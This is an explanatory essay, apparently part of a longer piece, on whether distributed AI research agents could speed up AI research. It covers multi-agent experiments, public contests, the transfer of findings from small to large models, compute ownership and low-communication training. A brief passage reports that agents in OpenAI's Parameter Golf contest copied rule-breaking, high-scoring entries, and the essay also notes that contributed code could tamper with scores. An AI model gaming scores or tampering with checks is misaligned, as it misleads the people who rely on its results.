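*AutoScientists*, a May 2026 study from Harvard University (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), compared nine collaborating agents with Karpathy's single-agent loop. Both setups worked on the same small training program and used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The nine agents shared a log of experiments, a list of dead ends and a forum. Three analysed results and proposed experiments, and six ran them. The agents criticised one another's proposals before using chip time on them, and could form new teams when a line of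 work stopped producing results.

The team cut the error from 0.998 bits per byte to about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while the single agent needed 65. Gao and colleagues then started both from a program that the team had improved to 0.9777 and gave them the same list of dead ends. The team reached 0.9730 in 93 experiments, accepting six further changes and a recalibration of the starting score to allow for noise. The single agent found no improvements in 100 experiments. The team's first change was to the order of two operations in the attention mechanism, and the single agent never proposed it.

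Both sides had the same budget of training runs, but the team used more language-model time because its agents also had to read, argue and reorganise. The comparison is fairest, then, when training runs cost much more than language-model time.

Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On the training program, agents working in complete isolation reached a best score of 0.9833, compared with 0.9777 for the full system. Agents that kept the shared record and the forum but had to work in teams the researchers had fixed in advance also reached 0.9833. Agents that chose their own teams at the start and then had to keep them reached 0.9806. On this task, the benefit of a shared record seems to have depended on how the agents divided the work. On other tasks, isolated agents did almost as well as the full system at predicting a dangerous side effect of drugs,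 but less than half as well at predicting how cells communicate.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, compared teams with independent agents more directly. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents identical resources and either let them share notes or kept them apart. A group solved a game if any member did. These are the average success rates over 25 games:

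| Size of group | Independent agents | Communicating team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

On one game, teams of five succeeded in 65% of their attempts, while none of 64 solo attempts did. Results varied a lot between games. The teams solved only four of the 25 games, but they got further than independent agents in 18 and did slightly worse in seven. Independent agents did better at first, because the teams had to spend effort on coordination.

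The same method worked on a problem closer to AI research, which was to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents produced a program of 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution and 3,160 for the best independent agent. On a set of programming tasks where agents had no reliable way to rank partial solutions, two communicating agents did no better than two separate ones. Park and colleagues concluded that sharing helps when agents have enough computing power and can measure whether a teammate's idea is an improvement. Otherwise, they may abandon a good solution for a worse one.

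How the agents divide the work matters too. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, by Shen, Yi and colleagues (March 2026), compared three arrangements on a version of Karpathy's program that runs on an ordinary gaming chip. The first was a single agent. In the second, three workers made separate changes and a coordinator tried to merge the successful ones. In the third, specialists in architecture, optimization and efficiency took turns editing one program before testing it. All three included a record of earlier attempts.

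In 50 rounds of five-minute training runs, the parallel workers found seven improvements and the specialists found three. However, the parallel workers could make up to four training runs per round, while the specialists normally made one. The parallel workers also got stuck on a single idea, repeatedly shrinking one part of the model. The specialists tried more varied combinations of changes, but their jointly written code crashed more often. Shen and colleagues used GLM-4.6V and GLM-4.7, which are much weaker than current models, so code written by newer agents may crash less often.

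### Copies of one model tend to think alike

Crowding also occurred in *Athanor*, an experiment at ByteDance. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a small model that had only been pre-trained, and told them to raise its scores on six kinds of task. After 104 hours and about $12,000 of computing, the team's model averaged 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the original developer's post-trained version. The agents' thinking accounted for only 9% of the cost, so the extra discussion that teams need may add little to the total cost when the experiments are expensive.

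Within the first hour, all four agents had independently chosen the same public dataset, out of 447 available, as their main source. It made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. One agent later noticed this and trained a new model on other data, but dropped it because it scored near 55 when the team's best was near 62. Zhou and colleagues think the narrow range of ideas was the clearest limit on the team.

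This could be an advantage for a distributed takeoff, because separate owners may use different models, prompts and data. But owners who all rent the same leading model could crowd together as these agents did. Agora's workers also crowded, despite using three models from two companies, so using a few different models may not be enough to prevent it.

The ByteDance agents also shared much more once they had a reason to. For nearly 16 hours, they sometimes read one another's files but wrote no notes for their teammates and used none of one another's models. Then the operator told them the final result would be the team's best model. An agent fetched a teammate's model 56 seconds later, and the agents made 57 such exchanges by the end. One agent found a way to stop its model from getting trapped in repetitive answers, and within six hours all four agents were using it. After hour 21, every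 new record combined work by several agents.

Nvidia, Harvard, ByteDance and the other research teams each chose their agents' goal, paid for the chips and could read everything the agents wrote. A single owner can change its agents' incentives by sending them a message, but separate owners have to decide for themselves whether sharing work is worth it.

### A thousand entrants and one referee

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest is the largest well-documented case of separately owned agents working on an AI research problem. For eight weeks in 2026, entrants competed to train the language model that best predicted unseen web text. The weights and training code together had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight H100 chips. OpenAI supplied a starting program, the data and the scoring scripts. Runpod, a cloud company, contributed $1 million of computing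 power.

OpenAI received more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants. The vast majority of submitters mentioned using AI agents, which made it easier to set up experiments, understand unfamiliar code and try speculative ideas. In a separate category for unusual approaches, half the entries listed on the leaderboard beat the starting program's 1.22 bits per byte, and the best reached 1.12.

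Because submissions were public, good ideas spread quickly. One entrant compressed the weights after training by storing them less precisely, and a later entry took compression further by building on a third person's work. Many submissions were small changes to whichever entry was leading at the time. One participant and their agent published a running bulletin that explained the leading approaches to everyone else.

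Bad ideas spread the same way. Some submissions got unusually good scores by breaking the rules, and other agents copied them and built on them. An agent that looks only at scores can't tell a breakthrough from a violation, and the violation may well score higher.

OpenAI reproduced every entry on its main leaderboard. One training run took ten minutes on eight chips, which costs about $4 at $3 per chip-hour, so running all 2,000 submissions once would have cost about $8,000. Human judgement about what the rules allowed was scarcer than computing power. For example, one valid entry let the model keep learning from the test text, but only from passages it had already been scored on. Learning from a passage before being scored on it would be cheating, and the two programs might look very similar. Hundreds of submissions sometimes arrived in a day, too many for OpenAI's staff to inspect by hand,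 so they built an AI system to flag the ones that needed human review. Participants also made tools to check whether their entries followed the rules.

This is evidence that ideas can pass between many owners and accumulate. But OpenAI set the problem and judged the entries, and much of the computing power was free. Entrants could also gain recognition by publishing, since OpenAI was using the contest to find talented researchers. Without a prize to win, a start-up that made a valuable discovery might keep it secret.

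### Strangers' agents in mathematics

EinsteinArena, a public website run by researchers at Together AI and Stanford University, is a more open experiment, though it concerns mathematics. It offers agents a set of unsolved problems, a leaderboard, a discussion board and the program that scores each solution. Anybody can send an agent. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents set new records on 11 of the site's 15 problems between March and May 2026. Some improvements were very small, including one of about one ten-millionth to a circle-packing record.

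The best-known result concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the record stood at 582 balls for about 40 years, and by 2025 other researchers had raised it to 593. Several agents on the site tried to reach 594. One found a much better starting arrangement, in which the balls still overlapped slightly. Another used an easier formula to shrink its overlaps almost to nothing. The second agent then noticed that many of the numbers describing the arrangement were close to whole numbers, and rounded them to get an exact solution.

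Bianchi and colleagues, the site's own researchers, then had agents extend the method and reached 604. This added ten balls to the record, after outsiders had added one. But the outsiders' result had passed through agents with different owners, who were competing for first place and could see one another's best solutions. The site does not require owners to identify themselves, so the exact number of people who took part is unknown.

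### Open research networks

Several projects aim to do this for AI research, without a central organiser. Hyperspace is a network in which people's computers run research agents and send the results directly to one another. Hyperspace's *AGI* (2026), the project's public description, reports 660 agents and 27,247 experiments in five fields by April 2026. A sample data file with the same totals lists only 1,369 machine-learning runs, 13 search-engine runs and no finance runs, and does not explain the rest of the experiments.

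The evidence that these agents improved on each other's work is thin. Hyperspace reports that after one agent found a better way to set a model's starting weights, 23 others adopted it within hours. The method, Kaiming initialization, was already standard, so this shows the spread of a known technique. The leaderboard also mixes very different machines: the top agent had an H100 and an error of 0.997, while the runner-up had an ordinary processor and an error of 2.509. The page presents these as results from a night of 333 experiments, yet it lists 564 runs for the top agent alone.

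According to the data file, nobody has tested the results for statistical significance. Hyperspace's cryptographic check confirms only that a computer performed a certain calculation, not that a research finding is correct. Agents also grade one another's papers, and those that score at least 8 out of 10 count as breakthroughs and are used as inspiration for further experiments. If the graders share a blind spot, the network will amplify the mistakes they miss.

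Another project, autoresearch@home, adds a shared memory to Karpathy's loop. Baggio's *Autoresearch@home* describes the aim as letting hundreds or thousands of agents learn from earlier experiments, avoid duplicate work and build on each other's results. BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* reports that the project grew from 13 agents to over 80 in four days and completed more than 2,000 experiments. Some agents began verifying results or analysing statistics without being told to. One agent produced 5,895 hypotheses that nobody tested, which suggests that such a network is limited more by chip time than by ideas.

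These figures are second-hand and don't include a comparison with isolated agents. The record may also have been incomplete. On launch day, a user complained that links to the experiments' code led to missing pages. The project's maker, posting as austinbaggio, replied that they had chosen to rely on GitHub, as Karpathy's original does, rather than store the code in the shared memory. Without the code, agents can read about an experiment but cannot check it exactly.

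MAGNET, from the company Holo Studio, is the most ambitious of these designs, but its distributed parts have the least evidence behind them. In *MAGNET*, Kim and Park (2026) propose that many owners run automated research on different subjects, merge their models and earn rewards recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. They demonstrated automated research on three of the company's own projects and trained a language model with 618 million weights on a single chip. They had not yet shown that merging works across many owners or opened the reward system to the public.

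### When checking is cheaper than finding

Checking the 604-ball arrangement means comparing about 182,000 pairs of balls, which a computer can do quickly, but finding it required a long search through arrangements that did not work. Results in automated AI research can also be easier to check than to find. Agora's workers made 1,124 scored attempts, but reproducing the best one takes a single run. If a discovery takes N experiments and a check takes k, then checking takes k/N as much work as finding. Prime Intellect's rule of eight runs per record would add less than 1% to a search of 1,000 experiments.

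This saving disappears if the community has to check every claim. Agents also make claims easy to produce, and someone who faces no penalty for weak ones can submit a hundred. EinsteinArena therefore accepts a new leading result only if it beats the old one by a minimum amount. It also requires each agent to solve a small computational puzzle before registering, so creating thousands of accounts takes a lot of computation.

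Noise makes checking harder, because a community that keeps the program with the best score will tend to keep the luckiest one. If 100 equally good programs each get a score with random error, the top scorer will on average look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. With 1,000 programs, this rises to about 3.2, so a bigger community needs stricter checks. In the ByteDance experiment, the agents retested 23 of their best models, and 19 had scored better the first time than their average in later tests. The mean difference was only 0.4 points, but differences of that size often mattered in the final days of the search. AutoScientists handled this efficiently by repeating an experiment only when the gain was small enough to be luck.

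Repeating a test does not reveal whether agents have tuned their work to it. Every Agora worker used the same 200 texts to choose improvements, and the verifiers used them too. If a change suited only those texts, all 165 verifications could still have succeeded. Kim and Park warn about the same problem in their own work. Their system tried about 5,000 ways of classifying the same 592 videos, so some of its success may be specific to those videos, although they also checked its results by leaving out one type of video at a time.

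The usual remedy is a second test that the agents never see. On the one Zhou and colleagues used, their team's model scored 48.2, against 47.9 for the developer's version, so the improvement was not just an artefact of the first test. But someone has to keep a hidden test secret, and a community of strangers would have to trust that person. The test also becomes less reliable if agents can query it repeatedly. Mathematical constructions avoid these problems because anyone can check whether the balls in an arrangement overlap.

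The checking program can also be wrong. EinsteinArena's original kissing-number checker was not precise enough to tell a valid arrangement from one with tiny overlaps, and Bianchi and colleagues had to rewrite it to use 80 digits. In Agora, a worker gave an untested hypothesis a placeholder score of −1. Lower scores were better, so the server listed the hypothesis as the leading result until someone fixed the error.

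Finally, running a stranger's code is risky. EinsteinArena checks solutions in an isolated environment even though they are only lists of numbers, and a contribution to AI research is usually a program. Agora's winning method had grown over many contributions to 83 linked files, and anybody who built on it had to run all of them. That was reasonable because Nvidia owned every worker. If the contributors were strangers, any of those files could steal data or tamper with the score, so each participant would need to isolate the code or have someone inspect it.

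Kim and Park's proposed answer to dishonesty is a deposit. Each participant puts down an amount B and loses a share s of it if caught cheating, along with all future rewards. By their analysis, cheating does not pay if

s·B + γR / (1 − γ) > G

where R is the reward per round, γ is how much the participant values a reward one round later compared with now, and G is the gain from cheating. With a deposit of 100, total forfeiture, a reward of 1 per round and γ of 0.99, a cheat would lose the equivalent of 199. But the formula assumes that the network always catches cheats. If it caught only one in ten, the expected loss would be about 20, and a false result worth more than that would be worth submitting.

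## Whether discoveries in small models carry over to large ones

A discovery can pass every check of this kind and still be useless to a leading AI company, because the checks only show that it helps a small model. The speedrun that Prime Intellect's agents worked on uses a model with 124 million weights, while Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has a trillion. How much outsiders can add to the acceleration depends on whether findings from small models still hold in models thousands of times larger.

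### Extrapolating from small runs

Even the richest developers have to extrapolate, since nobody can afford to try dozens of designs at full size. They rely on scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its developer uses more computation to train it. A common form is

L(C) = E + A / C^α

Here L is the validation loss and C is the amount of computation. E is the loss that no amount of training would remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The developer estimates A and α from experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an α of 0.093 for small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. With that α, ten times as much computation removes about 19% of the loss above E.

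On a graph with logarithmic axes, the loss above E falls in a straight line as computation increases. A developer can therefore train several small models, draw a line through the results and extend it to a much larger size. To judge a new training method, the developer draws a second line for models trained with that method. If the new method needs half as much computation at every size, the lines are parallel, and small models are enough to measure the gain for large ones. Otherwise, the gain depends on the size of the model.

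The gain from a discovery may shrink in larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the standard optimizer, with ten alternatives. The best were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW on a model with 0.1 billion weights, a saving of 29%, but only 1.1 times as efficient on one with 1.2 billion, a saving of 9%.

The benefit of a discovery may also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending this trend to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

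Small errors in measuring loss also matter, because loss falls so slowly as computation increases. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in computation if α is 0.05, which is near the low end of published estimates.

### Two years of the NanoGPT speedrun

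In the main version of the speedrun, contributors compete for the fastest run on eight H100 chips. An April 2026 analysis by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, found that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. They cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. At $3 per chip-hour, a run at the latest record costs about 57 cents.

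METR's researcher used Claude to help classify each record by where its main idea came from:

| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7× | Switching to FlashAttention 3, a faster program for the attention mechanism |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | 3.0× | Adding shortcuts between layers in a pattern borrowed from another type of network |
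| Invented during the contest | 1.6× | The Muon optimizer |

The three factors multiply to about 31, allowing for rounding. Most of the gain therefore came from applying research that others had already published. Entrants became more inventive as they caught up with the literature. Only one of the first 20 records introduced a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. But the Muon optimizer alone sped up the contest 1.35-fold (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024, *Muon*), so all the other inventions together added only about 1.2-fold. A community like this would probably slow down if leading laboratories and universities published less.

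Most individual improvements were small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from one period in 2025 that each saved between half a second and four seconds.

The improvements carried over to somewhat larger models. The contest has a second track for a model with 350 million weights, and Hans Gundlach reports in *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* that most of the progress there came from scaling up the small track's innovations, essentially all at once. The total gain at 1.5 billion weights looked similar to the gain at the small track's 124 million, though slightly smaller. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. Entrants may, for example, have found a schedule of update sizes that suits only the small model. These results are reassuring about modest increases in size, but they are weak evidence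 about models with a trillion weights, because 1.5 billion is only 12 times the small track's size.

### Muon's route to a trillion weights

Muon is the best evidence that a discovery from a small public contest can reach a very large model. The weights in each layer of a network form a grid of numbers, or matrix. At every training step, the computer calculates another matrix of the same shape, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. AdamW rescales each of these numbers separately. Muon treats the matrix as a whole. It takes a running average M of recent changes, which is mathematically a combination of independent patterns, each with its own strength:

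M = UΣVᵀ

U and V describe the patterns, and Σ contains their strengths. A few strong patterns can dominate the update. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which keeps the patterns but makes them equally strong. Two patterns with strengths of 10 and 0.1 would both end up with a strength of 1, so the model also learns from the weaker one. Calculating UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Jordan and colleagues report that models trained with Muon learned over 30% more from the same data, while training time increased by less than 3%.

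Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, tried Muon on Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot had to add weight decay, which continually pulls weights towards zero, and adjust the size of the updates for different parts of the model. For Kimi K2, Moonshot added a further technique to keep training stable. *Kimi K2* (2025), the company's report, says that Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, without any sudden jump in loss. Kimi K2 has about 8,000 times as many weights as the speedrun model, although it uses only 32 billion of them at a time.

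Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5 because models learn faster with it and it allows larger batches, according to LMSYS (2025). *Gram Newton-Schulz* describes Muon as becoming the optimizer of choice for state-of-the-art language models, but notes that the computation each Muon step requires grows rapidly with model size.

This is hard to reconcile with the shrinking advantage that Wen and colleagues measured, since Muon was one of the optimizers they tested. The numerical settings may explain part of the difference. Wen and colleagues tuned these thoroughly on models with up to about half a billion weights, then extrapolated them to 1.2 billion. Qiu and colleagues derived rules for how the settings should change as a model grows. Muon stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights when they followed these rules, but the advantage quickly disappeared when they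 scaled the settings incorrectly. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the 1.1-fold figure comes from models trained on unusually large amounts of data for their size.

In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models at Nvidia, with up to 72 billion weights. Muon still beat AdamW, and it worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse. A batch is the text a model processes before each update, and a larger one lets a developer divide the work among more chips. Nobody could have discovered this advantage in a contest limited to eight chips, so small experiments can lead developers to underestimate a method as well as overestimate it.

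Muon's inventors did not need a large cluster, but somebody with one had to make their method work at full size. Outsiders can therefore contribute to frontier models if a large developer is willing to scale up their methods. The developer will probably do this for only a few discoveries, and a long list of apparent improvements from automated loops would make choosing harder. Weak comparisons also make it harder to tell which improvements are real. Wen and colleagues found that changing a single setting in a widely used AdamW recipe could double its speed, so many of the twofold gains claimed for new optimizers probably came from comparing them with a badly tuned AdamW.

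### The records credited to AI agents

Four of the 77 speedrun records credit an AI agent alongside a human. The agents came from Hiverge, Intology, Aster Lab and Dualverse AI, which had all built specialised systems for this kind of work. Three of the records involved changes such as dividing the training more efficiently among chips and rewriting low-level code. For the fourth, Dualverse AI's system altered the training schedule. It also found that the software had been silently ignoring one of the settings, a bug that human entrants had missed for months.

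METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, and none as a new invention. It did not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because a few recent human records picked at random would get similar ratings.

There are other reasons to be careful with these records. The agents may have learned relevant ideas from their training data. Nobody outside the four companies knows how many attempts failed, how much computing power the agents used or how closely people directed them. METR also points out that a small model on eight chips may have little in common with a frontier model, and that pre-training is only one part of AI research.

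Agents have set further records since METR's analysis. Prime Intellect's agents did so on the optimizer track in May, and a post collected in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026) credits an AI research system from the group Recursive_SI with cutting the main record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34 in June. Agents can evidently make the kind of improvement that usually wins this contest, but people developed Muon, which mattered far more outside the contest.

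### Gains that appear mostly at large scale

The history of AI suggests that small experiments are less informative. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the source of this gain by removing well-known improvements from small models, one at a time and in combination. The improvements they tested together accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements they couldn't test, the total was still less than a hundredfold.

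They could explain much more of the gain by assuming that some improvements become more valuable with scale. At 2023 computing budgets, they estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted a factor of 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360, and the first two account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

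If this is right, small developers have benefited much less from algorithmic progress than large ones. For a developer with a very small budget (10¹⁶ calculations), the whole gain from better algorithms could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware expected in a decade. The university whose cluster never grows would also gain less than in the earlier example. At the 1.6-fold yearly rate that Gundlach measured in the speedrun, three years of progress would give it the equivalent of about four times its original computing power, instead of 27 times.

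Small experiments can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. In 2020, an influential study advised developers to spend extra computation mainly on larger models and less on additional data. A 2022 study found that model size and data should grow together. Later researchers attributed the first study's mistake partly to the small size of its experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods might even harm small models but help large ones. An automated loop that keeps only immediate improvements would discard such methods.

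The transformer is a more encouraging case for outsiders. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage grows with model size, using models with at most 29 million weights, fewer than in Karpathy's training program. Someone with a modest budget could have noticed this by testing several sizes and comparing how quickly each design improved as it grew. Most automated loops test only one size. Testing three or four would cost more, but would give large developers a much better reason to take a result seriously.

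The 88% figure depends on a very long extrapolation from those small models, and a slight error in the LSTM's slope would change it considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, and their study stops at 2023. But their evidence fits the speedrun quite well. Gundlach saw no sign that any of the speedrun's innovations becomes much more valuable with scale, so its entrants may be good at finding modest gains that carry over to large models and less likely to find an innovation as important as the transformer.

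Even modest gains don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues got a 7.9-fold gain when they combined the improvements they had tested, but multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. If ten owners each publish a 10% improvement, a developer who adopts all ten should expect a total gain of less than the sum of the published gains.

### Whether experiments must grow with frontier models

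If only experiments near the size of a frontier model are informative, research will need more computing power every time frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence of this in the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. Extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power by choosing and designing experiments better if σ is well above 1, but not if it is close to zero.

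Whitfill and Wu tried two models. The first counted all research compute equally, and gave a σ of 2.58. The second counted how many experiments a company could run near the frontier:

E = x · K_research / K_training

K_research is the compute available for experiments, and K_training is the compute a frontier training run needs. The factor x depends on how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to large ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. This model gave a σ of −0.10, which is effectively zero. It therefore implies that, with a fixed stock of chips, plentiful automated researchers would soon run out of useful experiments, while the other model implies that they could keep speeding up progress.

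The same formula shows how much x matters to outsiders. Suppose a university's yearly compute is a ten-thousandth of what one frontier run needs. The university can do one informative experiment every ten years if x is 1,000, and ten a year if x is 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If frontier runs kept growing at that rate, the number of informative experiments a university could do each year on a fixed cluster would fall by about three-quarters annually unless x rose to compensate. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because developers would use them in the frontier run as well.

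The data are too weak to choose between the models. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. Their second model therefore effectively treats the number of frontier experiments as constant, even though they wanted to measure the effect of that number. The ratio is also doubtful, because Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests that experiments and other development work used several times as much compute as the final runs.

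The question was still open a year later. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow that way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck.

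### An experiment that could settle it

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes two tests. One is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much budget size affects what they discover. The other is to take algorithms that work in small training runs and try them in large ones.

The second test would reveal the most about how much outsiders can contribute. Researchers could take the speedrun's innovations, along with a random sample of ideas that entrants had rejected, and test them at perhaps five sizes between 100 million weights and the frontier. They would have to retune the settings at each size, because Muon's advantage can vanish without retuning. Before each larger run, they would predict the result from the smaller ones. If the predictions stayed accurate up to the frontier, that would mean that x is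 large and that a small laboratory's results are useful. If they got worse at each step, only developers with large clusters could tell which discoveries were useful. Testing the rejected ideas would show how often small experiments miss something valuable.

Khona and colleagues at Nvidia ran a partial version of this test for a few optimizers. The full version needs enough computing power for a frontier training run, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge, so very few organisations could carry it out. Companies that train frontier models probably have some of the answers already, from years of deciding which small experiments to scale up, but they have a commercial reason to keep them private.

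## Where the computing power would come from

Outsiders would need computing power for three jobs: running research agents, running the agents' experiments, and training a large model on what they learn. The experiments are the easiest to distribute. Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs in May averaged about 1.4 chip-hours each, and no run had to exchange data with another while in progress. Hundreds of owners with a few chips each could do the same work, as long as they shared the results. Experiments on models close to frontier size would still need a large cluster.

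Agents can also work from almost anywhere, because an agent mostly exchanges text with the language model that drives it. The model is harder to move, because a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight, and a server with eight H100 chips has only 640 gigabytes of chip memory. So most owners will pay a provider to run the best models for them.

The newest chips are much better than older ones at running agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the capacity for agents but only half of the raw computing power, according to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on the same research. By Epoch AI's index, one of the newest Blackwell chips can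 serve eight times as many agents as an H200, though in a test with Kimi K3 it ran at only about half the speed the index predicted. Older chips in universities and small companies are therefore more useful for experiments than for running agents.

Training a large model is the hardest job to scatter, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI counts computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

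Owning chips is different from using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers were using this much at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
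| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together that is about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running by then. Epoch AI thinks most of the remaining 62% went to smaller language-model developers, companies serving open-weight models, systems that recommend posts and adverts, and AI for images, biology and robotics. Outsiders who wanted these chips for research would have to outbid their current users, and chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026.

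The leaders may also take much of what is left. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their combined share grows by a third each year. They would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI doesn't present this as a forecast, since nobody knows whether the two companies can keep growing that fast.

Universities are in a weaker position. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study of 500 systems, found that companies' share of total performance had risen rapidly since 2019, while that of governments and academia had shrunk. Much of the hardware is at very large sites. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* reports that the 96 sites Epoch AI was tracking in November 2026 had 15.8 million H100-equivalents, including 2.1 million at the two largest.

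The division between countries is just as uneven. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the Chinese total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. That is about 60% more than OpenAI alone was using a few months earlier.

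China rents about a fifth of its computing power abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, and a US rule issued in November 2026 could cut off much of that. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. If the US enforces it, developers elsewhere could suffer too, because many of them build on Chinese open-weight models.

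### Why ordinary training needs fast links

To train a model on many chips, developers usually use data parallelism, in which each group of chips gets a copy of the model and different text to learn from. After every step, the groups average the weight changes they calculated, so the copies stay identical. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers also split each copy across several chips, which pass intermediate results to one another many times during a step.

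Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) compare the speeds of the links between chips in *Agora: Collective and Permissionless Internet-Scale Pretraining of Large Language Models*. (Their system is unrelated to Nvidia's Agora.) Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in the same data centre exchange tens. The internet connections of universities and individuals typically carry hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousandth of the speed that training software is designed for.

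Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long training would take if people used the ordinary method over home internet connections. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, and its training took about 235,000 updates. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, exchanging the data for one update would take about eight days, so the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

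Every chip also has to wait for the slowest one. When Meta trained its 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Meta could swap in spare machines and restart from a saved copy. A network of volunteers would have more trouble, since its members can switch off their computers at any time.

### Training with rare communication

Most efforts to get around these limits build on DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a Google DeepMind study, let several sites train separately for long periods and combine their work only occasionally:

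1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others. In the main experiment, H was 500.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved from the starting point.
4. The sites average these changes.
5. An "outer" optimizer uses the average to update the starting weights. Every site receives the new weights and begins another round.

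For M sites, the last three steps are

Δ = (1/M) · Σ (θ_old − θₘ)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

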